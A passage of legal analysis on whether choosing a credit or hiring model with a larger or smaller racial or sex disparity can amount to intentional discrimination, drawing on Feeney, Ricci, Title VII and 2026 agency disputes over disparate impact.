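A lender that refused a fairer model may have adopted its current one without intending to discriminate. But under *Feeney*, a decision-maker can also discriminate by reaffirming a policy, so the refusal could show intent from then on. The lender might reply that it doubted the fairer model's smaller gap between groups would hold for new applicants. A court could check whether the lender had required the same proof for its current model.

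### Extreme in the range or unusual in practice

A model can be close to the least fair end of the range and still be typical of what the lender's developers would produce. An optimiser finds the ends of the range by searching for them, but the models produced by ordinary training may cluster anywhere in between.

Suppose the lender's ordinary training produces models with an average gap of 18 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about one model in six has a gap of 19 points or more, so the deployed model's 19-point gap is unremarkable. If the average is instead 9 points and the standard deviation is 2, the same gap is five standard deviations above average and needs an explanation. Both cases are compatible with a range of 4 to 20 points. A model in the middle of the range can also be suspicious. For example, a gap of 12 points would be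 odd if nearly all ordinary models had gaps of about 5.

To distinguish these cases, an expert needs a reference distribution of the gaps that the lender's own procedure would have produced if nobody had considered race. The expert could build one by retraining at random, much as Laufer and colleagues did when they searched for fairer models.

The expert would need the features, target, settings and data that the lender had at the time, since later data can't reveal what it knew. The expert would also have to repeat the lender's selection rule. If the lender kept the most accurate of 200 models, the right comparison is with the winners of other 200-model contests and not with single models. If $k$ of $K$ simulated winners have a gap at least as large as the deployed model's, the probability of such a gap under ordinary training is estimated as

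$$p = \frac{k+1}{K+1}$$

With 9 such winners in 999 contests, $p$ is 1 percent.

Even when a lender's model falls in the worst 1 percent of its reference distribution, the chance that the lender acted intentionally can be far below 99 percent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lenders deliberately choose a disparate model, and all 10 end up in the worst 1 percent of their reference distributions. About 10 of the other 990 will end up there by chance, so about half the lenders with this result would not have acted intentionally.

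The simulation also has to include the lender's legitimate aims. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), an expert compared an electoral map with thousands of computer-drawn ones to show that legislators had sorted voters by race. The Supreme Court discounted the comparison because the simulations left out the legislators' partisan aims, which could also explain the map. A lender could object to a simulation that left out the cost of defaults. In June 2026, the Court blocked an order against Alabama's electoral map because, as Knappenberger reports, the lower court hadn't considered whether legislators had acted in good faith. The Court may not give a private lender the same benefit of the doubt as a legislature, but both decisions show how cautiously it infers intent from patterns.

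### Why an unavoidable disparity doesn't prove innocence

A defendant can't rule out intent just by showing that no model this accurate has a smaller gap. That calculation takes the accuracy requirement, features and target as given, and someone may have chosen any of these for its effect on the gap.

Suppose an employer's analysts find that every model with at most 80 errors favours men by at least 6 points, while a limit of 84 errors would allow a model with no gap. A manager who wants to hire fewer women therefore sets the limit at 80. The 6-point minimum is correct, and the deployed model may be the fairest one allowed, but the manager has still discriminated on purpose. A reference distribution wouldn't reveal the manager's intent either, because every simulated model must meet the same limit.

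The history of a test requirement might show intent. Duke Power, the company in *Griggs*, introduced its test requirement for new employees on July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court decided the case on the tests' effects. But under *Arlington Heights*, such timing is relevant evidence of purpose, even if no equally accurate test had a smaller racial effect.

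A proof that the gap was unavoidable can even help the plaintiff. The Court in *Feeney* was willing to infer intent when harm was both known and inevitable, and the harm to women meets both conditions if the manager saw the proof before setting the limit. The employer would then need to show a legitimate reason for the limit.

Business necessity wouldn't excuse the manager, because under section 2000e-2(k)(2) of the U.S. Code an employer can't use it as a defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. Evidence that the job requires high accuracy can still help to persuade a court that the employer set the limit for that reason rather than to exclude women.

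### Three ways to use group data

If choosing a model because it has a larger gap between groups is intentional discrimination, choosing one because it has a smaller gap might be too. That depends partly on how the developer uses information about race or sex.

A developer can measure the gap between groups in several finished models and deploy the model with the smallest gap. The chosen model doesn't use the protected trait, so two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their race. Black and colleagues consider many such techniques clearly lawful.

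Using the trait as an input is much riskier. Langlade and colleagues' credit model, for example, adds 2 points for women and predicts default when the total is above 10. A claimant could prove the unequal treatment by changing the entry for sex and running the model again. Regulation B, the federal credit regulation, forbids lenders to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, but it lets them use age in a statistically sound score as long as being 62 or older doesn't count against an applicant.

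Under section 2000e-2(l) of Title VII, an employer may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Dai and colleagues' fairest model effectively sets a separate cut-off for each group, so an employer using it to score a hiring test would probably break this rule.

For a points-based model, using the trait as an input has the same effect as using different cut-offs. Write $s(x)$ for the points from everything except sex, and let $f$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. Then

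$$s(x) + 2f > 10 \quad \text{is the same condition as} \quad s(x) > 10 - 2f$$

Women therefore face a cut-off of 8 points and men a cut-off of 10. An employer probably could not avoid the ban by building the difference into the model as points.

Training with a penalty on the gap is harder to classify, because the developer uses group data only to set the model's weights. An opponent could argue that the trained model uses stand-ins for race, such as neighbourhood. Black and colleagues accept that the law is unclear on some newer techniques.

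### What *Ricci* allows

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because too few minority candidates had done well. On the captain exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of both Black and Hispanic candidates. The city said it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, but white and Hispanic firefighters sued it for disparate treatment and won.

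The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can take such a race-based step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The large difference in pass rates wasn't enough, because it proves only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact case. The Court also reasoned from section 2000e-2(l) that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't take the greater step of discarding the test to get a better racial balance.

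But the Court added that Title VII doesn't prohibit an employer from considering how to design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity, as long as it does so before giving the test. Timing could therefore be decisive for a model too. Comparing gaps before launch resembles designing a test, while cancelling scores applicants already have resembles what New Haven did. Replacing a model only for future applicants is probably closer to design, because they have no results to lose.

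A search for fairer models could also produce the evidence that New Haven lacked. An employer that finds an equally accurate alternative and confirms its smaller gap on held-out data has a much better reason to expect liability than one that has only a difference in pass rates. This evidence would help most if the employer had already scored applicants and wanted to withdraw the results.

### The dispute over choosing the fairer model

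Black and colleagues argue that choosing a fairer model before launch is not disparate treatment. The developer compares models on records of past applicants and makes no decision about any individual because of race. Since many models are equally good, nobody can legitimately expect the developer to use a particular one. Black and colleagues distinguish this from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down admissions policies that used race to tip decisions about individual applicants. They compare model selection to choosing a site for a new school with integration in mind, which even some conservative justices have accepted.

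Opponents can answer with the reasoning in *Ricci* that New Haven's good intentions didn't matter because the city had acted "because of race". Suppose models A and B are equally accurate, and a lender picks B because its racial gap is smaller. A white applicant whom B rejects but A would have approved can argue that race determined the outcome, even though B doesn't use race.

*Feeney* helps the lender because the lender chose B to reduce a disparity, not to harm white applicants. Its position would be even stronger if it always picked the model with the smallest gap, whichever group fared worse. It is unresolved whether a court would treat choosing a model as a design decision or as a decision about the people the model will later score.

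Critics of disparate impact want the Supreme Court to go further than *Ricci*. Justice Scalia's separate opinion there predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the question is now ready for the Court. The Office of Legal Counsel contends that the EEOC's guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race. Morenoff argues that even the Office's opinion concedes too much, because he finds no basis in the text of Title VII for any disparate impact liability.

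Kim, who co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, and Johnson replied to the Office in November 2026. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the opinion mischaracterises how plaintiffs prove disparate impact and misreads the statute's text and purpose.

The government's recent statements don't directly settle whether a developer may choose the fairer of two equally accurate models. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that the Office also rejected EEOC guidelines encouraging voluntary race-conscious hiring preferences. But preferring individual applicants because of their race is different from comparing models that ignore race. In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring-test guidelines for review, according to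 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The uncertainty may discourage firms from measuring disparities at all. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how employers now struggle to decide whether to keep testing. In lending, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) predicts that some firms will search less for fairer models because their own analyses could support "reverse discrimination" claims. For example, replacing a variable might help one group but create a disparity for another. A lender that stops measuring leaves a record like that of the lender with one model, which makes intent harder to prove. The lender is also less likely to notice that a variable is a proxy for race.
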